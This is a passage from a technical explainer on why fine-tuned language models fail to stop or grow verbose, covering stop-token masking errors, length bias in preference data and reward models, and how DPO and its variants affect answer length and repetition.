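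The proof constructs a network that behaves this way, so it shows only that the fault can happen. To see how often it does, the researchers fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on Wikipedia passages and had it continue their openings using greedy decoding. It was still writing at the 500-token limit in 37.9% of cases, although very few of the real passages were that long. In simpler recurrent networks, up to 12% of greedy continuations ran past 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence, but none did when the researchers sampled from the whole vocabulary. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) also points out that training only on finite text doesn't prevent this.

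Welleck and colleagues prevented endless output by changing the model so that the stop token's probability can only rise as the text goes on. Their setting for GPT-2 was a minimum rate of 0.25% per token, which pushes that probability past 50% after about 277 tokens, and greedy decoding must then pick the stop token. No continuation reached the length limit, but perplexity rose from 20.9 to 27.3. The forced ending would also cut off any answer that needs to be longer. A less drastic fix is to keep the stop token among the candidates whenever decoding discards unlikely tokens.

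Comparing greedy decoding with sampling from the whole vocabulary helps diagnose why a model fails to stop. If the model stops only when sampling, it gives the stop token a reasonable probability but ranks another token higher. If it doesn't stop with either method, its training may have contained too few endings.

### Endings that training never showed

The stop token can be lost in several ways between the dataset and the point where the loss is computed, and the problem won't be visible in the training curve. The stop token is only one of hundreds of tokens in each example, so the average loss can fall smoothly while the model learns nothing about stopping.

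Sometimes the software never adds the stop token. The developer vwxyzjn reported in *Learning to generate EOS tokens* that models fine-tuned with TRL, a widely used training library, sometimes never learned to stop, mainly because the software could prepare training data without putting a stop token after each answer.

Cutting long examples to a fixed limit also removes their endings. This does less harm when many examples end before the limit, because a cut example still correctly shows that its text did not end earlier. The model only lacks examples of stopping beyond the limit. The harm is greater with reasoning traces. If the limit is 4,000 tokens and most traces run to 10,000, the model sees hardly any traces that end, and few final answers. If the software adds a stop token after the cut, it teaches the model to stop mid-sentence.

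The hardest mistake to notice involves padding. Training software processes several examples together and fills out the shorter ones with a padding token. It then applies a *loss mask*, which excludes the padding from the loss. Some models have no padding token, so developers often use the stop token instead. If the software masks every position that holds this token, it also masks the real stop token at the end of the answer.

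In the forum thread *GPT2 finetuned with eos token will never yield eos token during generation*, a GPT-2 user described putting stop tokens in the training text. The loss fell steadily, but every output ran to the maximum length. The user eventually found that the software always masked the padding token. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* warns of the same mistake.

When the stop token is masked out of the loss at the end of an answer, the likelihood loss still lowers its probability a little at every other position, and nothing raises it at the end. A base model that used to stop occasionally could therefore stop less often after fine-tuning.

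A mismatch between stop tokens has much the same effect. A base model may use one token to end a document, while the chat format uses another to end each turn. For some models, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, Hugging Face advises developers to set the stop token explicitly to match the chat format. Otherwise the model may correctly produce the token that ends its turn, but the software won't recognise it and will continue generating text.

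A model without a working stop token can look like a looping or verbose model, because it has to keep writing after it has finished its answer. It may restate the answer, invent the user's next question or repeat a closing phrase. Text that goes wrong only after a complete answer suggests a stopping fault, whereas text that goes wrong halfway through a problem suggests the model hasn't learned a step.

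### Checks on the data and the loss mask

The quickest checks come first, since a wrong setting can imitate almost any training fault.

1. **See which stop tokens the software obeys.** Forgather's *eos and generate stopping*, a software guide, gives a single line of code that prints them. If the list is empty, only the length limit ends an output. If it names the wrong token, the settings file needs correcting, and the model may be fine.

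2. **Print a few training examples after all processing, with each token beside its label.** Every reply should end with the stop token that the chat format uses, and that token should have a real label. In much of this software, the label −100 marks a position that the loss ignores. Padding should have it and the real stop token should not. The forum thread *Why does the falcon QLoRA tutorial code use eos_token as pad_token?* contains code that keeps the label on the first stop token in each example and masks the later ones. In a conversation with several replies, that rule would mask the ending of every reply but the first, so a separate padding token is safer.

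3. **Count the endings in the whole dataset.** The useful figures are the share of replies with a labelled stop token, which should be close to 100%, and the share of examples that are exactly as long as the limit, which are probably cut. For reasoning data, the marker that closes the trace needs the same count.

4. **Measure the stop token's probability on example answers that the model hasn't trained on.** If it is low at the real endings, the model hasn't learned to stop, and the earlier checks probably missed something. If it is high there but very low after earlier sentences that already complete the answer, the examples themselves are likely to be too long. Comparing their length with minimal sufficient answers will show by how much.

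5. **Run the loop detectors on the training text.** A teacher's traces need this most. In the graph experiments one looping example in a thousand was enough to do harm, so a low rate isn't a reason to skip the step. The share of duplicate four-token sequences should also be compared between datasets, because a single repetitive set can spoil a mixture.

6. **Compare the student with its teacher.** Both should answer the same prompts at temperature 1, and then continue the same unfinished traces from just before a loop begins. Similar lengths point to copied habits. If the student writes much more, the places in the teacher's traces where its loss is highest show which steps it has not learned.

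7. **Retrain from the previous checkpoint with one change.** Restoring the stop token's label or removing the looping traces will do for a first run, and a repeat with another random seed shows whether the difference is larger than chance. If the fine-tuned checkpoint already stops properly and the released model doesn't, the fault came in later, perhaps from a reward that ignored stopping.

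## Checking preference data and reward models for length bias

When a fine-tuned checkpoint answers briefly but the released model is verbose, preference training is the next stage to check. The preference pairs may favour longer answers, and the reward model may learn a stronger preference for length than the pairs contain. The evidence about this stage mostly concerns verbose answers rather than loops or overlong reasoning.

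### How length enters the score

A reward model gets its scores from the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. It is the formula given earlier, which can also be written in terms of the difference between the two scores:

p(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Suppose every 100 extra tokens add 0.2 to an answer's score. If two answers are otherwise equal, 100 extra tokens raise the longer one's chance of being chosen from 50% to 55%. With 300 extra tokens, that chance is about 65%, and with 1,000 it is 88%.

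A reward model can learn a length bonus from a small imbalance. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the training pairs, and the reward model can detect only which answer is longer. It fits the data best by scoring the longer answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. It gives that bonus to the longer answer in every pair, including the pairs where people preferred the shorter one.

Reinforcement learning can turn a mild preference into a strong one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the model that this training would reach at its optimum:

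new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(R / β)

Singhal and colleagues set β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting checkpoint, to 0.04. If two answers start out equally probable and one scores 0.6 higher because of 300 extra tokens, the longer one ends up exp(0.6/0.04) = exp(15) times as probable, or more than three million times. Real runs stop long before this point, but they also shift probability toward the longer answer.

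### How much of the reward came from length

The length-only reward experiment described earlier was part of Singhal and colleagues' study of three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to open questions. Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains pairs of dialogue replies written by a model, one when prompted to be helpful and the other when prompted to be unhelpful. For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model and used it to train a version of Llama-7B by reinforcement learning.

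| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of score and length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before reinforcement learning | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

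To calculate the last row, the researchers sorted outputs into 20-token length bands and compared scores before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so almost all the improvement came from outputs getting longer. The improvement on Stack depended less on length, probably because outputs there were already close to the token limit.

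This calculation attributes to length the effects of anything that comes with it, including useful content. One WebGPT prompt asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate. Before reinforcement learning, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards it gave a better but verbose answer, which correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails but also discussed glass, cups, salt and sand.

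Language models standing in for human raters judged that the length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward models. Its outputs beat the fine-tuned model's answers in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for the learned reward models. The judges may have favoured length, but this can't fully explain the results. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the fine-tuned model and kept the longest, it won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these answers were longer than those from the model trained on the length-only reward. Training for length therefore changed something else too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

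#### Changing the training and changing the data

The researchers then tried to stop the growth in length, first by changing the reinforcement learning. They tripled the drift penalty, rescaled the rewards, subtracted a penalty for length, and left long outputs out of the updates. On WebGPT, three of these changes cut the average from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128, still above the starting 100, but they also lowered the reward. The length penalty and the removal of long outputs each worked on only one dataset, and on the others the reward did not rise. Making outputs longer was evidently one of the main ways training raised the reward.

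Changing the preference data had a larger effect in one case. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until, at every size of length gap, the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one. On Stack, this reduced the correlation between the reward model's scores and length from 0.55 to −0.09. The policy trained with the new reward model averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the model averaged before reinforcement learning, and the simulated judges preferred it to the standard policy in 57% of comparisons. Since the procedure was otherwise the same, the original pairs caused some of the extra length.

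Balancing worked less well elsewhere. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation with length was still 0.62 after balancing. Another change was to add pairs that ranked a prompt's own rejected answer above a preferred answer to a different prompt. This weakened the correlation on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. It also cut the average WebGPT output to 139 tokens, but RLCD outputs became longer.

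Balancing the lengths of responses in preference data isn't always enough. In the table, WebGPT had the smallest length imbalance in its pairs, but its reward model had the strongest correlation with length. Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently the reward models ranked each training pair and found that the models learned little from most pairs. The models' confident rankings tended to follow length, whether they were right or wrong. Reward models seem to rely on length most when they can find few other patterns in the data.

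The bias also depends on what people were asked to judge. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and reinforcement learning with it didn't lengthen outputs. This makes sense, since a short refusal is often harmless. But when Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on pairs that covered both helpfulness and harmlessness, in *Loose lips sink ships*, its scores rose strongly with length. They treated length as a confounder, something associated with both the answer's content and people's choices, and trained a second, smaller model to absorb the influence of length.

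### When a longer answer is better

The argument mentioned earlier, that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information, comes from Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They split the quality that a judge sees in an answer into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

*Desirability* covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, estimated using entropy, a measure of how varied and unpredictable the answer is.

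The researchers tested this by having GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval prompts in different ways and comparing the results with its ordinary answers. Repeating an ordinary answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. So did that of answers filled with broad, unrelated details. More detailed answers won more often than ordinary ones, and concise answers won less often. Human judges agreed with GPT-4 on this:

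| Instruction to GPT-4 | Human judges | GPT-4 as judge | GPT-4, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

Length control made GPT-4's verdicts agree less with people's, which supports the earlier objection to length control. Hu and colleagues also gave the same kinds of answer to ten reward models, and all ten scored detailed answers highest and concise ones lowest. People preferred the answers in the same order, so the ranking alone doesn't show that the reward models were wrong, although Hu and colleagues present it as length bias.

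The split between desirability and information mass is harder to establish than the win rates. Hu and colleagues assume the two parts are additive, and their estimate of information rises steadily with word count in ordinary answers, so it can't easily separate information from length. The repeated answers and the answers with irrelevant detail are better evidence, since they show length alone isn't enough to win.

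More information isn't always useful either. One AlpacaEval prompt asked whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 as judge chose a discussion of more than 575 words, while people chose a much shorter answer. In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers to clinical questions were systematically longer than the losing ones, and that preferred answers tended to score lower on safety-critical criteria. For long-form writing, however, *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) treats detail as a legitimate merit, and short texts are more common among its rejected responses than among its chosen ones. How much a reward model should favour length therefore depends on the prompt, and a model that learned to value detail from essays may wrongly favour it for questions with one-line answers.

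### Newer reward models can penalise length

Developers have since tried to remove length bias from reward models, sometimes with the opposite result. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each problem, they took one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words) from a small Llama model. They then asked the same model to lengthen the correct solution without changing the answer, which produced solutions averaging 477 words. A reward model that judged only correctness would prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution was short or long.

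The first two columns of figures below show how often each reward model preferred the correct solution. The last two show the correlation between score and length on other prompts. The first correlation is calculated across all the answers in RewardBench2, a general test of reward models. The second is calculated across 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, then averaged over 512 prompts.

| Reward model | Short correct | Long correct | Pooled correlation | Same-prompt correlation |
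|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | −0.06 |

The 2023 DeBERTa model showed clear length bias. It couldn't tell correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but chose the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was much longer. The four newer models did 7.5 to 25 percentage points worse when the correct solution was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect.

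Some of that drop may have another cause. A small model wrote the long solutions and may have introduced mistakes or clumsy explanations, which a good reward model should mark down. A mild penalty for length could also be reasonable, since a school problem rarely needs a 477-word solution. But choosing a wrong solution over a correct one because the correct one is wordy is still a fault.

On RewardBench2, all five models tended to score longer answers higher, including the four that penalised length on GSM8K. This pooled correlation can mislead because it mixes prompts that call for long answers with prompts that don't, and because some of the longer answers are better. Reinforcement learning that compares rollouts for one prompt responds to differences within that prompt, where the correlations were much weaker, and slightly negative for the AllenAI model. All were far below the 0.55–0.72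 that Singhal and colleagues found, although the reward models in that study scored different prompts and answers.

The claim that reward models favour length is therefore too general. It was true of the older models these studies examined, but a newer one may favour length on open-ended questions, penalise it in mathematics, or do neither much. Someone with a verbose model has to test the reward model used to train it, on the kinds of prompt that produce verbose answers.

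### Auditing the preference pairs

The audit starts by comparing the lengths of chosen and rejected answers. The gap that the Olmo 3 developers reported doesn't appear in every dataset. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found that chosen answers in the Tülu 3 preference data averaged 443.9 tokens and rejected ones 441.3. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, the averages were 956 and 940 characters.

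An average length gap near zero doesn't rule out length bias. Suppose the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer in 95 pairs out of 100, and in the other five the rejected answer is stuck in a loop and is 2,000 tokens longer. The chosen answers are then 52.5 tokens shorter on average, yet the longer answer wins 95% of the time. This can happen in practice. In a dataset from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, built from small models' answers, the rejected answers were longer on average, and the paper suggests that some of them repeated tokens until they hit the length limit. Loops should therefore be removed before measuring the gap. The median gap and the share of pairs won by the longer answer are also more informative than the mean.

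Opposite biases in different parts of a dataset can also cancel out. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) built preference pairs for different kinds of user. The average length gap was close to zero, but the pairs for AI professors strongly favoured longer answers, perhaps because the labelling model reproduced a stereotype that professors want every detail. Splitting the pairs by source, labeller and type of prompt can reveal such biases, and questions that need only a short answer are worth a separate group.

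#### A classifier that sees only length

The next check is how well length alone predicts the choices. The simplest classifier always picks the longer answer, which gave the 55.7–63.1% in Singhal and colleagues' three datasets. A slightly better one fits the Bradley-Terry formula with length as the only input:

p(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (length of A − length of B)))

If the fitted *b* is 0.002 per token, 100 extra tokens add 0.2 to the score, as in the first example. The classifier should be fitted on one part of the data and tested on the rest. With 2,500 test pairs, chance alone can easily move its accuracy by two percentage points, so 51% is no evidence of bias. A straight-line fit can also miss a pattern in which very short answers lose but extra length makes no difference beyond a certain point, which sorting the pairs by the size of the length gap would reveal.

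The accuracy of the longer-answer rule is more informative when compared with the reward model's own accuracy. On WebGPT, the reward model was right on 61.5% of unseen pairs and the rule on 55.7%, so length alone was enough to get about half of the reward model's advantage over guessing. On RLCD, the figures were 80% and 63.1%, which left much more for the reward model to learn from content.

The length classifier can be highly accurate even if people chose answers for their quality, because the better answers may also have been longer. Reading a few dozen pairs in which the longer answer won can help show whether people preferred length or quality. If the chosen answer adds facts or steps that the prompt called for, the preference is probably legitimate. If both answers contain the same information, or the question needed only one sentence, the pair trains the model to be verbose.

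### Auditing the reward model

A reward model trained on balanced pairs can still be biased, as RLCD showed, so it needs separate tests. One test compares its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer with its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is shorter. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses the difference to measure length bias. A reward model that is right on 85% of the first group and 60% of the second has a bias of +25 points. A negative result means the model favours shorter answers. The two groups should be about equally difficult, or the difference may not come from length bias. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists test sets for this kind of check, including JudgeBiasBench, which has a subset for length.

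#### Rewrites that change only length

A more direct test is to change an answer's length, keep its content, and see how the reward model's score changes. Language models can do the rewriting, but they tend to change other things as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, describe a film review full of typos that a reward model scored at −7.6. They asked GPT-4o to change only whether the review began with a vowel, but it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions would wrongly suggest that changing the first letter raised the score by two points.

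Their remedy is to rewrite twice. In a length audit, the model first expands a short answer and then shortens the expanded version again. The estimate compares the two rewrites and ignores the original:

effect of length = score of expanded version − score of re-shortened version

Both versions have now been through the rewriter, so changes such as corrected spelling cancel out. Rewriting the review again to begin with a vowel left its score at −5.6, so the method correctly found no effect. The method estimated a much smaller effect of length in several leading reward models of the time than a plain comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may be an artefact of such comparisons.

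The cancellation works only if the rewriter makes the same unwanted changes in both directions. That is doubtful for length, because a model asked to expand an answer may add facts and a model asked to shorten one may drop them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to test reward models and language-model judges on 100 short questions, and found a 60.1% preference for the longer version. In their example, the short answer says that exercise strengthens muscles, reduces stress and improves cardiovascular health. The longer version also mentions jogging, resistance training, cortisol and a minimum of 30 minutes a day. A preference for the longer version could therefore be a preference for information, as Hu and colleagues argue.

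Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore also asked three people to judge each pair, a useful step in any audit. Across the five features they tested, which included length, lists and jargon, a feature's presence had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The reward models had learned preferences that people didn't share. They also examined 2,500 of the pairs used to train these reward models. When only one answer was structured as a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. An audit should count lists and headings as well as tokens, since rewarding formatting may also lengthen answers.

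Scoring three longer rewrites of each answer diagnoses length bias better than scoring one. The first rewrite restates the same points in more words, the second adds relevant detail, and the third adds true but irrelevant detail. Someone should check that the first adds no new claims. A reward model that scores only the second higher than the original is probably rewarding useful information. If it also scores the first or third higher, it is rewarding padding. The test should include questions that a short answer fully covers, where even relevant detail is more than the user needs.

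#### Letting the reward model choose

All these tests use a fixed set of answers, but a policy in training writes new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set can guarantee what happens when a policy trains on a corrected reward model. They construct four starting models for which the same reward model gets identical audit results. After training, one policy improves cleanly, one improves but picks up another bias, and two fail to improve.

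A published correction for length reduced the average pooled correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, all four newer reward models then favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction.

In the last step of the audit, the auditor samples, say, 64 answers to each prompt from the fine-tuned checkpoint, selects the one the reward model scores highest, and compares its length with the average of the 64. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two different starting models, or running a short round of reinforcement learning instead. If the selected answers are much longer than average and no better, the reward model is a likely cause of the verbosity. The auditor can then retrain it on balanced pairs and repeat the selection to see whether the data are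 responsible. If the selected answers are no longer than average, the cause is more likely to be the later training, or DPO's own loss if the developers used the pairs without a reward model.

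## Checking direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model to audit, but its loss contains a reward summed over the tokens of an answer. A model trained with DPO can become verbose because the preference pairs favour longer answers, because the sum gives longer answers more influence, or both. DPO can also make a model repeat itself, through a mechanism that has little to do with length.

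### The reward inside the loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, starts from the formula given earlier for the optimum of reinforcement learning, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old one times exp(R/β). If Z is the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1, solving for the reward gives

R(answer) = β × log(p(answer) / p_ref(answer)) + β × log Z

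Here p is the probability under the model in training, and p_ref is the probability under the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the checkpoint it started from. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels, which leaves

margin = β × log(p(chosen) / p_ref(chosen)) − β × log(p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected))

loss = log(1 + exp(−margin))

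Each of the two terms in the margin is an answer's *implicit reward*. Since the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, its logarithm is a sum:

implicit reward = β × [log(p(token 1) / p_ref(token 1)) + log(p(token 2) / p_ref(token 2)) + …]

Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-ratio is 0.02 for every token, so the model gives each token about 2% more probability than the reference model does. A 100-token answer then has an implicit reward of 0.2, and a 300-token answer has 0.6. The longer answer gets three times the reward only because it has three times as many tokens. The loss is 0.51 if the longer answer is the chosen one (a margin of 0.4) and 0.91 if the shorter one is (a margin of −0.4).

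A training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the same weight for both:

weight = β / (1 + exp(margin))

At the start of training, the two models are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5β, however long its responses are. A pair's weight shrinks as its margin grows.

### Bias in the pairs or bias in the loss

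The simplest explanation for verbosity is that the preference pairs favour longer answers and DPO learns this much as a reward model would. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that the loss contributes too. They say DPO overestimates the reward when the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one and underestimates it when the chosen answer is shorter, so the model learns more from long chosen answers than from short ones.

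The formula supports only part of this argument. An inflated margin makes DPO learn less from a pair. In the example above, the pair with the longer chosen answer has the larger margin and so the smaller weight, 0.40β against 0.60β. Long answers do have more influence, but this is because the update adds up a contribution from every token, as Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) point out in *SimPO*. The same is true of long rejected answers, so if longer answers lose as often as they win, training pushes them down about as hard as it pushes them up. The sum over tokens should therefore mostly amplify any length bias the pairs already have, whether towards longer or shorter answers.

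#### Answers twice as long from nearly balanced pairs

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, were the first to study verbosity under DPO. They trained Pythia-2.8B on two sets of human judgements, one of dialogue replies and one of summaries of Reddit posts. Chosen dialogue replies averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, while chosen summaries averaged 37.9 and rejected ones 35.2. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average, far longer than most chosen or rejected answers in the data. On the dialogue data, answers were already almost twice as long within the first tenth of a pass through the pairs, and they kept growing with further training.

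This experiment can't show whether the doubling in length comes from the loss or from the preference pairs, because every unaltered run used the same loss on pairs that favoured longer responses. The 5–8% gap in the pairs seems too small to explain a doubling, which might suggest that the loss is the cause, but reinforcement learning can also turn a slight preference into a large change in length, and DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

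The DPO model's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the training pairs, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in reward on answers that the trained model wrote itself. An audit that scores only the training pairs could therefore miss the length bias, so it should also include fresh samples from the model.

### Three altered losses

If verbosity comes from the loss, changing the loss while keeping the same preference pairs should remove it. Researchers have tried this in several ways, mostly to improve models rather than to find the cause.

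#### A length term in the margin

Park and colleagues subtracted a penalty of α per token from the reward and derived the loss again. The result, known as R-DPO, adds one term to the margin:

new margin = margin + α × (length of chosen − length of rejected)

With α at 0.01, a chosen answer that is 200 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 2 to the margin, which cuts the pair's initial weight from 0.5β to 0.12β. If the chosen answer is 200 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.88β. The model therefore learns mainly from pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter.

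On both datasets, answers stayed much closer to their original length. After two passes through the dialogue data, the model with the length term wrote answers almost half as long as ordinary DPO's, and GPT-4 as judge preferred them more often, even though it is known to favour long answers. This suggests that much of the added text hadn't improved the answers. But the result doesn't show what caused the extra length, because the term would counteract a length preference from either source.

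R-DPO helped less in other experiments. When Meng and colleagues trained a version of Mistral-7B, ordinary DPO made its answers 62% longer and R-DPO made them 46% longer. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested R-DPO over repeated rounds of training and also found only a limited reduction in length.

#### Equal token counts

Lu and colleagues changed which tokens are included in the sum. Their method, SamPO, randomly samples as many tokens from the longer answer as the shorter one has, and ignores the rest when computing the margin. In the earlier example, it would use 100 tokens from each answer, and the margin would be 0 instead of 0.4. They compared SamPO with other losses on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 preference pairs, starting from two fine-tuned models. The table gives average tokens per answer and length-controlled win rates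 on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Tülu 2 13B, tokens | Win rate | Llama 3 8B, tokens | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 262 | 10.0% | 421 | 22.9% |
| DPO | 372 | 15.0% | 422 | 23.2% |
| Length term (R-DPO) | 250 | 13.4% | 377 | 27.4% |
| Equal token counts (SamPO) | 339 | 17.6% | 375 | 32.0% |
| Length-normalised reward (SimPO) | 336 | 7.8% | 375 | 31.3% |

DPO lengthened Tülu 2's answers by 110 tokens. Equalising the token counts in the loss reduced that increase by 33 tokens and improved the win rate. This is the clearest evidence that the loss contributes, since the preference pairs were the same. It also suggests that unequal counts explain less than a third of the growth in this model. DPO did not lengthen Llama 3's answers, even with the same pairs and loss. That model had already been through preference training and wrote long answers before DPO, so the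 starting checkpoint matters too.

Lu and colleagues also repeated Park and colleagues' dialogue experiment with Pythia-2.8B, and reported output lengths of 250 tokens for DPO and 113 for SamPO. They used greedy decoding with a limit of 256 tokens, so most of the DPO model's outputs probably reached the limit. Some may have been loops or answers that never reached a stop token. On the Reddit summaries, where the limit mattered less, SamPO's outputs were longer than DPO's, at 70 tokens against 54.

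In a further experiment, Lu and colleagues split UltraFeedback by length. They trained Tülu 2 separately on 27,000 pairs in which the chosen answer was longer, on 27,000 in which it was shorter, and on the full set. Before this training, the model averaged 49.7 on five benchmarks.

| Pairs | DPO | Equal token counts |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer chosen | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Shorter answer chosen | 40.6 | 49.7 |
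| All | 52.0 | 52.8 |

DPO damaged the model when the shorter answer was always preferred, and equal token counts prevented the damage. The loss clearly interacts with length, but Lu and colleagues report scores for these runs, not output lengths, so the experiment doesn't show that the loss causes verbosity. Another possible reason for the collapse is that DPO pushes down more tokens than it pushes up when the rejected answer is longer, and too much downward pressure can harm a model in ways described below.

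#### Length-normalised reward

SimPO, the method of Meng and colleagues, drops the reference model and divides by length:

reward = β × (sum of log p(token) over the answer) / (number of tokens)

SimPO calculates an answer's reward by dividing its log-probability by its length, and requires the chosen answer's reward to exceed the other's by a set amount. Meng and colleagues tested the division by removing it and keeping everything else the same. On AlpacaEval 2, answers from the Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback became 26% longer, and its length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. Many outputs contained long, repetitive passages.

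Suppose the model gives every token a probability of 50%. A 100-token answer then has a log-probability of −69, and a 300-token answer has −208. To rank a chosen 300-token answer above a rejected 100-token one, the model has to raise its average token probability on the longer answer to more than 79%. Training therefore raises the probabilities of long text, and very predictable text tends to be repetitive.

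This explains a fault in SimPO without the division by length, but DPO partly avoids it. DPO compares each answer's probability with the probability under the reference model, which is also low for the long answer, so both implicit rewards start at zero. On held-out answers, the correlation between length and average token log-probability was 0.82 without the division, 0.59 under DPO and 0.34 under SimPO. Dividing by length doesn't guarantee short answers, though. SimPO's answers were 13–26% longer than DPO's in three of Meng and colleagues' four set-ups, and 3% shorter in the fourth. SimPO had higher length-controlled win rates in all four.

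Preference optimisation can also make answers too short. In Lu and colleagues' dialogue test, SimPO's answers averaged 15 tokens. In one case, the preferred reply in the data offered to give the user some links, but the SimPO model wrote only "Sure!"

Meng and colleagues came closest to varying the pairs and the loss separately. They added length normalisation to DPO and trained on both UltraFeedback's original pairs, which are strongly biased towards longer answers, and pairs of Mistral's own answers, in which the chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths. Normalisation raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 21.0% after training on the biased pairs and lowered it from 26.8% to 21.7% after training on the others. We would expect this if the sum over tokens mainly amplifies bias in the pairs. But the two set-ups started from different checkpoints, and Meng and colleagues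 don't report output lengths for the normalised runs.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reduced the influence of extra length on the likelihood and produced outputs 10–40% shorter than DPO's, with better results. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models follow explicit length instructions poorly. Its method, response-conditioned DPO, learns content preferences separately from length instructions. The method reduced length bias and improved compliance with those instructions. Because it uses both an augmented dataset and a new objective, its success doesn't show whether the original data or the original objective caused the problems.

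### How DPO can cause repetition

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a *squeezing effect* in which, when DPO lowers the probability of a rejected answer, most of the lost probability moves to whatever was already most likely under the model.

The effect is easiest to see for a single token. When a training step pushes down a token with probability p, it lowers that token's raw score by η × (1 − p), where η is the step size. It also raises every other token's raw score by η times that other token's probability, so the most probable of these gains the most. The table shows the effect, in percentages, of one very large step (η = 1) on the invented lease example from the discussion of decoding.

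| Next token | Before | After pushing down "Purple" | After pushing down "The" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 40.0 | 46.2 | 23.2 |
| Rent | 25.0 | 24.8 | 33.9 |
| Stop token | 20.0 | 18.9 | 25.8 |
| Pets | 10.0 | 8.6 | 11.7 |
| Purple | 5.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

"Purple" loses only 3.5 percentage points, but "The" gains 6.2 because "Rent", "Pets" and the stop token also lose probability. After five such steps, "The" has 82% and the stop token 6%. Pushing down "The" instead spreads probability over all the alternatives, so the harm comes from pushing down something the model was already unlikely to write.

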